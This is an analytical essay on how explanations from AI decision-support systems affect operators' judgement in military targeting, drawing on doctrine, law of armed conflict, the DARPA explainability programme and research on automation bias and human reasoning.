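# How explainability of AI decision support affects human judgement in military targeting

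## AI recommendations in targeting and the decisions left to people

In military targeting, a decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a target or an action, which a person may accept or reject. Armed forces want such systems because drones, satellites, intercepted communications and human sources produce more material than analysts can read. The person's power to refuse separates a decision-support system from an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that an attack can follow at once when an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a combatant, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if somebody believes the output and acts on it.

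Militaries have used computerised aids for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes the older kind as rule-based, such as a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, using a formula that anyone can check and that always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large datasets, and many of them are opaque, meaning that users cannot follow how an input leads to an output. Opacity depends partly on who is examining the system, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) notes that even a person competent to understand a model in principle may fail in practice, because it has too many connections to trace or because its developers retrain it before anyone finishes reviewing it.

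*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues that militaries increasingly use newer AI systems to identify, select and nominate targets. It bases this on reports about Israeli operations in Gaza. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites media reports that the American Maven Smart System helped sustain the pace of strikes on Iran in 2026. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept" on one potential target after another, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

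An explanation is information, shown with a recommendation, about why the system made it. Explainability is how well someone can explain a system's outputs to the people who use them. Whether an explanation helps depends on what those people have to decide.

### From intelligence to strike

Armed forces organise targeting as a cycle, with phases that vary in number between doctrines. Blanchard and Bruun condense it to four: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) has six because it divides the planning more finely. In both versions the phases overlap and repeat.

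In a hypothetical case, a headquarters wants to stop an enemy brigade from coordinating its units. A decision-support system combines drone video, intercepted radio signals and records of vehicle movements, and recommends a two-storey building on the edge of a town as the brigade's command post, with a score of 0.92. Families live in the houses on either side.

The commander has already set the goal, probably with little help from software; Blanchard and Bruun regard direct support for high-level aims as more an aspiration than a reality. The recommendation arrives during target identification, when an analyst opens a file on the building. American doctrine provides for two checks here. In vetting, intelligence agencies examine whether a target is what it appears to be. This check is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to save it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation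 or a possible civilian use. In validation, staff ask whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when it may use force. Other staff match a weapon to the building and estimate the damage to the neighbouring houses, and software can assist with both tasks.

The commander then approves the target, rejects it or changes the plan. During the mission, people confirm that the building is still the right one, and a decision-support system may help by tracking vehicles or reporting that an expected person has arrived. Afterwards, analysts assess the effect, perhaps also with software. If they record only that the building collapsed, they do not learn whether it was a command post, and they count a mistaken recommendation as a success.

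Several people therefore handle the recommendation. Here, "operator" means anyone who reviews or approves a recommendation, from the analyst to the commander. Operators may have far less time than this account suggests. American forces use a faster sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) for targets that appear during current operations, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that staff may know these targets in less detail before an attack than those they planned in advance.

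Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers agents built on large language models that would merge sensor feeds for a command post before any operator sees the data. Such an agent could decide that a radar return at 45 miles per hour and a camera track at 38 belong to one vehicle, or send another sensor to look again, without human approval. She concedes that it is unclear how far militaries have got with this. In the invented case, such an agent might already have merged two sightings of a radio truck into one, or counted one truck twice, and the analyst would see only the resulting map. Davidovic concludes that human judgement in that part of the process becomes ineffectual, even where a person still approves the strike.

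### Four decisions about one building

After seeing the recommendation, the operators still have to decide whether the building is a command post, whether they can check further, whether the expected harm to the neighbours is excessive, and whether to strike.

Whether the building is the brigade's command post is a question of fact, which captured documents might one day settle. The score of 0.92 bears only on this question, and its meaning depends on how the developers produced it. If they calibrated it, then in conditions like those of the tests, about 92 of every hundred buildings with that score are command posts, but the score does not show which ones. If they did not calibrate it, 0.92 may mean only that this building ranks above another with 0.85.

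Even a well-calibrated score does not determine how much certainty an attack requires. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue that treating this requirement as one fixed threshold neither reflects targeting practice nor captures the balance in the law. So a score of 0.92 might be enough to attack an isolated bunker that is shelling a town, but too low to attack a building between two family homes.

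The law of armed conflict requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, including steps to verify the target. Another hour of drone video, for example, might show whether the people who come and go wear uniforms. Drone availability is a factual question, but deciding whether the extra hour is worth the risk that the command post will move is partly a matter of judgement.

Proportionality is the legal rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Applying it requires factual estimates, such as how many people sleep in the houses next door, how far the blast will carry, and how badly an enemy brigade needs the headquarters being targeted. Weighing the harm against the advantage takes judgement, because no common unit measures both a family's lives and a week of confusion in an enemy brigade. Two conscientious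 commanders could therefore hold identical estimates and lawfully reach different decisions. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) treats contextual, qualitative judgement as essential to the assessment. Where a strike may kill or injure civilians, the Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise forbid a decision reached "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

The law may permit a strike without requiring it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to consider the intelligence that an attack would gain or lose, and an enemy command post may be worth more intact if the staff can listen to its radios. There are also moral reasons for restraint. Wood and Rebera cite the "naked soldier" cases from the ethics of war, in which an enemy soldier who is bathing or enjoying the sunshine is a lawful target, but the person with the weapon hesitates. They argue that a targeting system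 may correctly identify who can lawfully be attacked but miss the features that make someone ask whether to attack. Developers cannot train a system on every factor that might matter.

Decisions about proportionality (whether harm would be excessive) and restraint (whether to hold back) are discretionary judgements, which rules constrain but do not settle. This matters in studies of explanations, because an experimenter can mark a factual answer about a building right or wrong but cannot do the same for a decision about restraint. Proportionality decisions can be marked only at the extremes, where an attack would be unlawful on any reasonable view.

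### Relying on advice too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Suppose a system identifies a building as a command post with a confidence score of 0.92, but the building is really a relief agency's radio room. An analyst who trusts the score and approves the target, even though drone video shows marked aid vehicles in the yard, makes an error of commission. Now suppose the building is a command post, but a clinic opened next door last week. If the analyst does not look for a clinic because the system raised no alert about one, that is an error of omission. An explanation of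 the recommendation may do little to prevent this second error, because it concerns only what the system flagged.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people give automated advice less weight than it deserves. An analyst who saw the system make a mistake last week might dismiss the 0.92 without opening the file, and a real command post would go on directing fire. Aversion can also kill civilians when the rejected advice is a warning. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the study, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own wrong judgement instead.

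Appropriate reliance lies between the two and means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires people to be able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. An analyst who accepts everything from a very accurate system gets good results but fails this test because she is merely complying. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) measures appropriate reliance by comparing a person's first answer, the advice, and the final answer. The comparison yields four outcomes, which apply to the invented case as follows.

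| Outcome | First answer, advice and final answer | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Correct self-reliance | Right at first, wrong advice, no change | The analyst recognises a relief agency's radio room and rejects the recommendation |
| Over-reliance | Right at first, wrong advice, change | The analyst recognises the radio room, sees the 0.92 and approves the target |
| Correct AI reliance | Wrong at first, right advice, change | The analyst takes a real command post for an ordinary office, then accepts the recommendation after review |
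| Incorrect self-reliance | Wrong at first, right advice, no change | The analyst takes a real command post for an ordinary office and dismisses the recommendation |

Every row depends on there being a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single objectively correct answer. If a system advised the commander that the harm to the neighbours would not be excessive, that advice would be partly moral, so a researcher could not simply count the commander's agreement as the right or wrong kind of reliance.

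### Four things called understanding

Governments have tended to require operators to understand the AI systems they use. The British defence principles, summarised in *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), require the relevant individuals to "appropriately" understand AI-enabled systems and their outputs. *Understanding for AI in UK Defence*, a guide to the same principle, uses "understanding" to cover transparency, explainability and context-specific training. A Political Declaration on military AI, quoted by Kahn and colleagues in the West Point study, commits states to training personnel to understand the "capabilities and limitations" of their systems. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. These requirements are not all the same, and the analyst might know at least four different things about the 0.92.

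She might know the evidence behind this recommendation: an aerial on the roof, bursts of encrypted radio traffic, and staff cars arriving at night. She can then go back to the video and look for the aerial herself.

She might also know how the model weighed the evidence, for example that the aerial accounted for nearly all of the score and the cars for almost none. If she then learns that the aerial belongs to a taxi firm, she knows that the recommendation has little support left, which the bare list would not have told her. This requires a faithful explanation, one that reports what actually drove the system's output. Plausible reasons that software composes afterwards could describe the building accurately but misstate how the model reached its score.

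The analyst might know how reliable the system is in general, for example that nine out of ten such recommendations proved correct in trials, without knowing why it picked this building.

Finally, she might know where the system fails. Testers may have found that it confuses command posts with relief offices and local radio stations, which also have aerials and generators, or that it does badly in towns unlike those in its training data. Wood and Rebera put much weight on such knowledge. They compare a good operator to an animal handler, who can tell from small cues what the animal is about to do, and they want operators to recognise the signs that a system has reached the limit of what it can do. They think explanations might help operators get to know a system but cannot be enough on their own.

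An on-screen explanation can show the operator the evidence behind a recommendation and, if it is faithful, how the system weighted that evidence. Testing reveals the system's overall reliability and patterns of failure, which someone then has to teach the operator. A person can have either kind of knowledge without the other. An analyst may read every item behind the 0.92 score without learning that the system misidentifies relief offices. A colleague who knows this may doubt the recommendation after seeing the aerial and the generator, even without an explanation.

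### What it would mean to judge better

People disagree about whether operators judge better when they learn why a system recommended a target, and they do not always mean the same thing by "better". Some favour explanations, some would put the effort into testing and training, and others think the pace of work and the organisation around the operator matter more than either.

Accuracy on the factual question about the building is an incomplete measure of an analyst's judgement, because it counts all errors equally. Suppose 92 of 100 recommendations are right. An analyst who accepts them all makes 92 correct decisions and approves eight wrong targets. A more sceptical analyst who rejects six of the eight wrong recommendations and ten of the right ones makes 88 correct decisions but approves only two wrong targets. Which analyst judged better depends on how serious it is to miss a command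 post and how serious it is to strike a relief office.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials and the researchers varied how they presented its advice. Participants in one condition followed correct advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% and 35.4% in another. Appropriate decisions were therefore higher in the second condition, at about 67% of all trials rather than about 62%, even though participants caught fewer of the AI's errors. They were more willing to agree with the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. For targeting, that ability is a better measure than the overall rate of appropriate decisions, because the person is there to catch the rare wrong recommendation.

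Discretionary judgements cannot be scored by counting correct answers, so they have to be assessed by how the commander reached them: whether she had the facts about the houses next door, gave them weight, and could defend the decision to someone who knew what she knew. A change in how often commanders approve strikes does not show any of this by itself. A commander who refuses more often after reading explanations may have noticed the families next door, or may only have found another reason to hesitate.

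## The case for explaining recommendations to operators

Supporters of explanations argue that people cannot properly supervise a system if they know only what it recommends. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, called explainable AI "essential" if military users were to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their systems. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, goes further and argues that commanders may not ethically or lawfully use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they deploy it. Filler calls the alternative "control grounded in understanding".

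The three arguments for explaining recommendations to operators concern catching errors, trusting a system as much as it deserves, and answering for a strike. If one is wrong, the others could still hold.

### Checking the grounds

The most practical argument is about errors:

1. Decision-support systems sometimes recommend civilians or civilian objects as targets.
2. An operator who sees what a recommendation rests on can compare it with other evidence and discover some of these mistakes.
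3. An operator who sees only the recommendation has less to compare, and will discover fewer.
4. Explanations therefore help operators to catch errors.

In the invented case, an analyst who sees only the score has to check the whole identification from scratch, but if she also sees the evidence behind it, she can check particular things, such as who owns the aerial.

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, shows why the grounds of a recommendation may need this scrutiny. Systems often classify people by proxies, features that tend to accompany whatever makes someone a lawful target. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army, but where fighters wear no uniform, a system may combine many weak proxies. *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely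 they were to be militants, using features such as frequent changes of phone and address. The report's accuracy is disputed, but in a system like the one it describes, an operator who learns from an explanation that a man's rating rests on a new phone and a new address can ask whether the war has driven him from his home.

Wolf expects less of operators than supporters of this argument do. He doubts that anyone could retrace every step a system took to reach a recommendation, given the number of features and the time available. He thinks a "human plausibility test" is more realistic, in which the operator looks at the proposed target and perhaps some of the data behind it, and asks, "Does this look right?" She needs to see at least some of that data to have any chance of catching a mistake. Her chances probably also depend on her training, her working hours, the time she has and how understandable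 the system is.

Operators can also catch errors without an explanation, by checking something the system did not use. According to *+972 Magazine*, the people reviewing Lavender's proposals made one such check by confirming that the target was male. Fresh drone video of the building would be a much better check, and it could reveal a relief office even if nobody knew why the software had picked the building. A defender of explanations can answer that an analyst with one drone for one hour needs to know where to point it, and that she can learn from an explanation that the case depends on the aerial. But the explanation might also keep her looking at the aerial and away from the clinic next door. Only experiments can settle whether operators who see explanations catch more wrong recommendations.

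### The duty to verify a target

If explanations do expose errors, the law may oblige attackers to use them. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are lawful military objectives. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which would bind them too.

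"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Wolf interprets this to mean that a precaution is feasible when its humanitarian benefit, mainly the number of civilians it spares, outweighs its military disadvantages. These include delay, extra staff, danger to the attacker's own troops and the escape of real targets. This weighing makes the duty unusual, since a state cannot excuse a deliberate attack on civilians by arguing that refraining would have put it at a military disadvantage.

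An explanation counts as a precaution only if it makes a mistaken attack less likely. The legal claim therefore depends on the factual claim that explanations help operators catch errors. A display that operators like but that exposes no mistakes does not help fulfil the duty to take precautions, however cheap it is.

Even if explanations help, whether reading them is feasible depends partly on how often the system is wrong. Wolf contrasts a system that errs in two recommendations out of ten with one that errs in one out of a hundred. Suppose a staff reviews 1,000 recommendations, spends two minutes on each explanation, and catches half of the errors by doing so. Those roughly 33 hours would keep 100 wrong targets off the list with the first system and five with the second. A commander might still think that sparing five buildings full of civilians is well worth 33 hours of staff time, and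 the law sets no standard for weighing one against the other. But the case for reading explanations is weaker with the more accurate system, and weaker still when a target such as a missile launcher is about to move.

The staff could instead require a higher score before the system proposes a target. Wolf gives an illustration in which a strict threshold makes only one in 100 proposed targets wrong but misses half of the real ones. A person who reads explanations can reject the recommendation that rests on a taxi firm's aerial and keep others with the same score, which a threshold cannot do, but she will also reject some real targets by mistake. The duty to do everything feasible may require a staff to adopt several of these measures rather than choose one.

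Wolf also argues that the duty begins well before an analyst opens a file. It covers choosing how to classify targets and which features to use, because a mistake in either choice can kill civilians. If that is right, a military that chooses between an opaque system and an equally accurate one with useful explanations is making a decision about precautions. If it chose the opaque system, it could not later excuse an error by saying that its analysts had no explanation to read. These arguments do not establish a general legal right to an explanation. The claim to one is strongest for planned targets where the system already offers an explanation, staff have time to read it, and trials have shown that reading it exposes errors.

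### Trust that matches reliability

The argument from trust looks beyond the single recommendation:

1. Operators make avoidable mistakes when they trust a system more or less than its reliability warrants.
2. Explanations teach them where the system is strong and where it is weak.
3. People who know this rely on the system where it is strong and doubt it where it is weak.
4. Explanations therefore bring trust into line with reliability.

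This reasoning motivated the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha say it was meant to help end users, such as an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from a system that sifts large amounts of data and often raises false alarms. The analyst has to decide which recommendations to report and which to pursue. DARPA wanted systems that could explain their reasoning to her, describe their own strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they would behave in future. Eleven teams built such systems, another studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory oversaw the evaluation.

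*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) sets out the evaluators' model, in which explanations should improve the user's mental model of the system and her performance, and these improvements should in turn produce appropriate trust. DARPA planned to test this by comparing people who received full explanations, partial explanations, or no explanations, and people who used a conventional system that could not explain itself.

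About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies, 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through an online labour market. Turek, who was then running the programme, summarised the results in 2021 in *Explainable AI (XAI); Evaluating Difficult Decision-making*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter. They were more useful when the AI was wrong and particularly valuable in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could also make performance worse.

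A supporter of explanations would most want the finding about wrong advice for targeting. Users' preference for explanations is much weaker evidence, since people may like explanations that do not improve their decisions. Turek also reported that users trusted a self-driving car significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself, but more trust is an improvement only if they had trusted the car too little before.

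In one of the medical studies, radiologists saw software-selected examples of how an algorithm detected a collapsed lung. They then predicted the algorithm's answer better than they could identify the condition itself. The explanations had taught them something about the algorithm, but a person can predict an algorithm's answer without being able to tell whether it is right. An analyst who can predict that a system will call a building a command post still has to find out whether the building is one.

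When the programme ended, its managers concluded that no single form of explanation suits everyone and that researchers still needed better ways to measure whether explanations work. They had also qualified an initial assumption that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to explain. In one project, software compared the evidence behind an image classification with the evidence the model had relied on in training to correct mistakes. This raised accuracy in telling similar aircraft apart from 87.5% to 88.9%. The small gain suggests that a military need not always give up accuracy to get explanations.

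Later critics doubt that explainable AI has helped the DARPA programme's intended users much. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that explanation methods have mostly helped developers debug their models, and that they serve no group well. It also notes that detailed explanations can lower trust by alerting people to a system's limits. Where those limits were real, lower trust would be a success by DARPA's standard, because the programme aimed for appropriate trust, which means little trust in a poor system.

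### Giving reasons for a strike

The last argument would matter even if explanations made operators no more accurate:

1. To exercise judgement over a strike, a person must decide for reasons that bear on this target, and to answer for the strike she must be able to state them.
2. A commander who relies on an opaque recommendation can state only that the system made it.
3. That the system recommended a target is not, by itself, a reason of the right kind.
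4. Such a commander has therefore not exercised judgement and cannot answer for what she did.

Filler argues that trusting an algorithm without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report.

A sceptic will dispute the claim that a recommendation is not a reason. If a system has been right about 92 of every 100 buildings, its recommendation is evidence about the next one, just as a reliable informant's tip is evidence even when the informant won't name a source. Defenders of the claim can reply that investigators looking into a strike on a relief office would want to know what the commander believed about that office, which a success rate for other buildings would not show. Those who prefer testing answer that human advisers' reasoning is opaque too.

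Another weakness of the argument is that the commander's reasons for a strike need not be the system's. If her analysts have watched the building and seen staff officers come and go, she can give a full account of the strike even if nobody knows why the software flagged it. The argument therefore applies mainly where the operator has little besides the recommendation, as with the army targeter who kept clicking "accept". An explanation of why the building looks like a command post also wouldn't give the commander any reason to think the harm to the neighbours acceptable.

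"Answering for" a strike can also mean either giving an account of it or bearing the blame. Filler gives the example of a ship's captain whom the navy relieves of command after a negligent collision, even though the captain was asleep when it happened. By that standard, a commander bears responsibility for a strike whether or not she understood the recommendation, and her failure to understand it may be part of what she did wrong. If she needs an explanation at all, she needs it to give an account of the strike.

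Filler also objects to putting much faith in records. Traceability means being able to reconstruct, from logs and data, how a system reached an output, while accountability means that a particular person must answer for the consequences. A perfect log of how the building came to score 0.92 does not make anyone answer for the strike. Filler warns that confidence scores and procedural checks can work as a "moral car wash", letting leaders feel that a technical process authorised the violence. Explanations could serve the same purpose. Turek's list of their uses includes justifying "actions taken and decisions made", and a commander could paste the system's three reasons into the file without weighing any of them.

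The objection shows that explanations do not create accountability, but they can still make it easier to enforce. Filler accepts that an audit trail supplies evidence for holding a commander to account. An explanation on the commander's screen before the strike is especially useful evidence because it shows what she had the chance to know. If it mentioned aid vehicles in the yard, she cannot say afterwards that nobody told her. But enforcement also requires someone with the authority to read the record and a named person they can question about it. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways accordingly recommend that the Pentagon make one individual accountable for each engagement in which AI generates or recommends targets, and that it preserve readable traces of the systems' reasoning.

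### What official texts require

Governments and international bodies have adopted parts of this case, though mostly in looser terms. The relevant texts come from NATO, the US Defense Department, the British Ministry of Defence, the states behind the 2023 Political Declaration, a UN group of experts on autonomous weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The US Defense Department's 2020 principles cover all its AI, while its *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers weapons.

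| Text | Covers | Main demand | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principles (2021) | AI in general | Explainability and traceability | Applications that are appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review and validation |
| Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Explainability | Technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain |
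| ICRC recommendations (2021) | Autonomous weapons | Explainability of effects | A ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
| British principles (2022) | AI in defence | Understanding | Appropriate understanding among relevant individuals, with the means to achieve it built into the design |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI | Training and traceability | Users who know a system's capabilities and limitations, and methods that defence personnel can audit |
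| US principles (2020) | The department's AI | Traceability | Appropriate understanding among relevant personnel, and auditable methods, data and documentation |
| UN experts' guiding principles (2019) | Autonomous weapons | Accountability | Human responsibility for decisions to use weapons |

None of these texts clearly gives an analyst the right to know why a decision-support system recommended a particular building as a target. One of NATO's principles has "explainability" in its name, but testers and auditors could satisfy much of it without showing the operator anything. The "relevant personnel" in the American directive might be engineers rather than operators. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also point out that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, so the clearest American wording on explainability does not apply to the software that recommends targets.

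American policy has also been changing quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid revision and asked what would offset the risks if it limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The military had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, but the latest public edition is from 2018. According to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new edition envisages AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

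Written commitments also need people to carry them out. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. The Pentagon had set out six tenets of responsible AI in a 2021 memo, which lacks the force of a formal instruction. Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach the tenets was authorized to hire ten people and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

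## The case for testing and training instead of explanations

Some critics of explainable AI accept that operators must understand the systems they use, but doubt that explaining each output is a good way to give them that understanding. They would rather analysts learn a system's reliability and weaknesses from test results and long practice. The philosopher Nathan Wood makes this case most directly in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), where he argues that explanations mainly serve the engineers who build and repair a system, and do much less for the soldiers who use it.

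### Explanations for engineers, training for operators

Wood narrows down the cases in which an explanation could help a user. He first sets aside autonomous weapons that contain little or no AI. A missile that homes in on radar emissions follows simple rules, and the soldier who fires it only needs to predict what it will do where she plans to use it. He then sets aside opaque systems in settings where he sees little risk of a targeting mistake, such as AI pilots trained for dogfights between fighter jets.

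Explanations also don't help with weapons that operate without supervision, because nobody is there to read them during the mission. Explanations given beforehand would not be useful either. What the weapon does may depend on the angle of approach, the light or the temperature, and a list of everything that might matter would be either too long to use or incomplete.

The remaining systems have a person who decides or can intervene, and they include every decision-support system. Wood grants that explanations look promising for these systems, but he sees problems with both short and full ones. A short explanation omits many of the small factors behind an output, perhaps including the one the system got wrong, while a full explanation takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training to understand. Explanations can also mislead, and an operator who has seen a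 hundred good ones may not notice a bad one.

He also worries that if a system provides explanations, an armed force may decide that anyone with general training can run it, or that people trained on one system can switch to another. Explainability would then become a "check box" for deployment, and the force would neglect the training that operators need most.

Wood still wants to keep explanations. He thinks they help designers train systems faster and troubleshooters find out why a system misbehaved, and he allows that they might help operators who already know their system well.

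Wood's dilemma applies less strongly to target recommendations than it first appears. An explanation can be useful without listing every factor. If staff learn that the score rests on a taxi firm's aerial, that is enough reason to doubt it. Staff may also have days to review a planned target, whereas Wood has the pace of combat in mind. His worry about institutions is a prediction, and he gives no example of a force that cut training because its software provided explanations.

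Wood uses the USS *Vincennes* as an example of what he thinks matters more than explanations. He attributes the deaths of the 290 people aboard Flight 655 to overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units. Kahn and colleagues describe nearly the reverse, a crew that overrode the system's correct identification. Both accounts support better training in when to rely on the system. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew might also have benefited from seeing why the system had classed the aircraft as civilian.

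### Handlers instead of users

As an alternative, Wood proposes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (July 2026) that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers, on the model of a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. He and Rebera also use this comparison with animal handlers.

A software handler would join the project while developers were still training the system. She would see its training data, its mistakes and how developers corrected them, and would try to trick or break it herself. During operations she would judge whether conditions suited the system, halt a strike if they did not, and be accountable for the outcome. Afterwards she would help technicians trace faults, learn what they had changed, and have some say in retraining. In the command-post case, an analyst with this experience might remember that the system had mistaken a fire station for a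 headquarters three times, and so check another low building with an aerial more carefully.

Wood thinks this familiarity produces trust. He draws on Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four qualities: being reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. An opaque system can show that it is capable and reliable by working in many different conditions. It might also earn a kind of ethical trust by holding back when a target is unclear or civilians are near. A system can have one of these qualities without another, since it may find enemy vehicles every time but take no account of the people standing next to them.

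The 2024 paper uses Wood's dog, Buddy, to illustrate familiarity. Buddy has six distinct ways of sniffing, one of which means he knows there is food nearby and hopes to reach it before Wood does. Wood could tell a stranger that this sniffing is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" An explanation on a screen can have the same problem. An analyst who reads that the aerial contributed 60% of a score learns little unless she knows how much aerials usually contribute.

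The analogy makes it plausible that people can work responsibly with a partner whose reasoning they cannot see, and that the handler remains responsible for what happens. It gives weaker support to the claim that familiarity makes people good at predicting what the partner will do. In 2024 Wood wrote that an animal psychologist would probably predict a dog's actions far worse than its handler would. In a footnote to the 2026 paper he concedes that owners do not always predict their pets' behaviour so well, and that some technical knowledge is also necessary. Familiarity may therefore increase an operator's trust in a system without making their predictions more accurate, and an operator who trusts a system in this way is prone to automation bias.

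Another difficulty is that analysts may get little feedback. A dog handler usually sees straight away that the dog has gone for the wrong person, but an analyst may never find out whether a building was a command post. Her instincts about the system could then rest on years of uncorrected guesses.

Wood lists other differences between dogs and machines. A frightened dog makes one mistake, while networked software can repeat a fault across many platforms. Software also fails in ways that dogs do not, such as through poisoned training data. Soldiers may also grow too fond of a machine, and he cites a report of one who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot. He now says that explanations could help a handler who knows her system or dull her instincts by making her feel safe, and that only research on real teams can show which. He calls the proposal a sketch and reports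 no experiment that tests it.

### Human colleagues are opaque too

Wood argues that trust does not require transparency, because soldiers already trust one another without seeing into one another's minds. Kovite (2019) explains in *I, Black Box* that people often do not know even their own reasons for a choice, and invent some without realising it.

In one experiment that Kovite describes, students memorised pairs of words. Those whose list included "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a brand of laundry detergent. They said they liked the box or that their mother used it, and nobody mentioned the words. In another, people chose the more attractive of two women in photographs and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenters switched the photographs, so that people were looking at the woman they had rejected. People noticed the switch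 only 25% of the time. Otherwise, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made, such as liking the woman's earrings.

Kovite applies this to Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 decided that a warning of an American nuclear attack was false. Petrov gave good reasons: five missiles were too few for a real attack, the warning system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He also mentioned "a funny feeling in my gut", and Kovite suspects that this feeling influenced him most. She accepts that introspection can work, since people identify an influence on their decisions quite well when it is noticeable and seems plausible to them.

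People also overestimate how well they understand other people's decisions. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked people recruited online to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a certain decision. Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people know. Each figure below is the average for a separate group of about 100 people.

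| Decision | Human, rated without explaining | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated without explaining | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a defendant's risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing video job interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain how the human and the algorithm made decisions lowered people's confidence that they understood either one, but much more for the human. Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that the judge or radiologist does the same. In a later experiment, participants first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist, and their illusion of understanding the radiologist shrank from 1.06 points to 0.36. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found a similar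 illusion about doctors in five experiments with 2,699 participants, reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*.

The illusion may help explain why people expect more transparency from machines than from humans. According to the *Supplemental Materials for The Human Black-Box*, participants wanted more transparency from an algorithm that screens job applicants than from a recruiter (5.66 versus 4.73 on a seven-point scale). They also wanted more from algorithms than from judges and radiologists, though the gaps were smaller.

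None of these participants was an officer assessing an analyst's report, so the results may not apply to military staff. If they do, a commander who demands reasons from software but accepts her staff's judgement without them is applying a double standard. She could end it by demanding less explanation from the software or more from the staff, and the experiments do not show which is better. Kovite herself cites the opacity of human reasoning as an argument for explainable AI, which she thinks could become easier to correct than people are.

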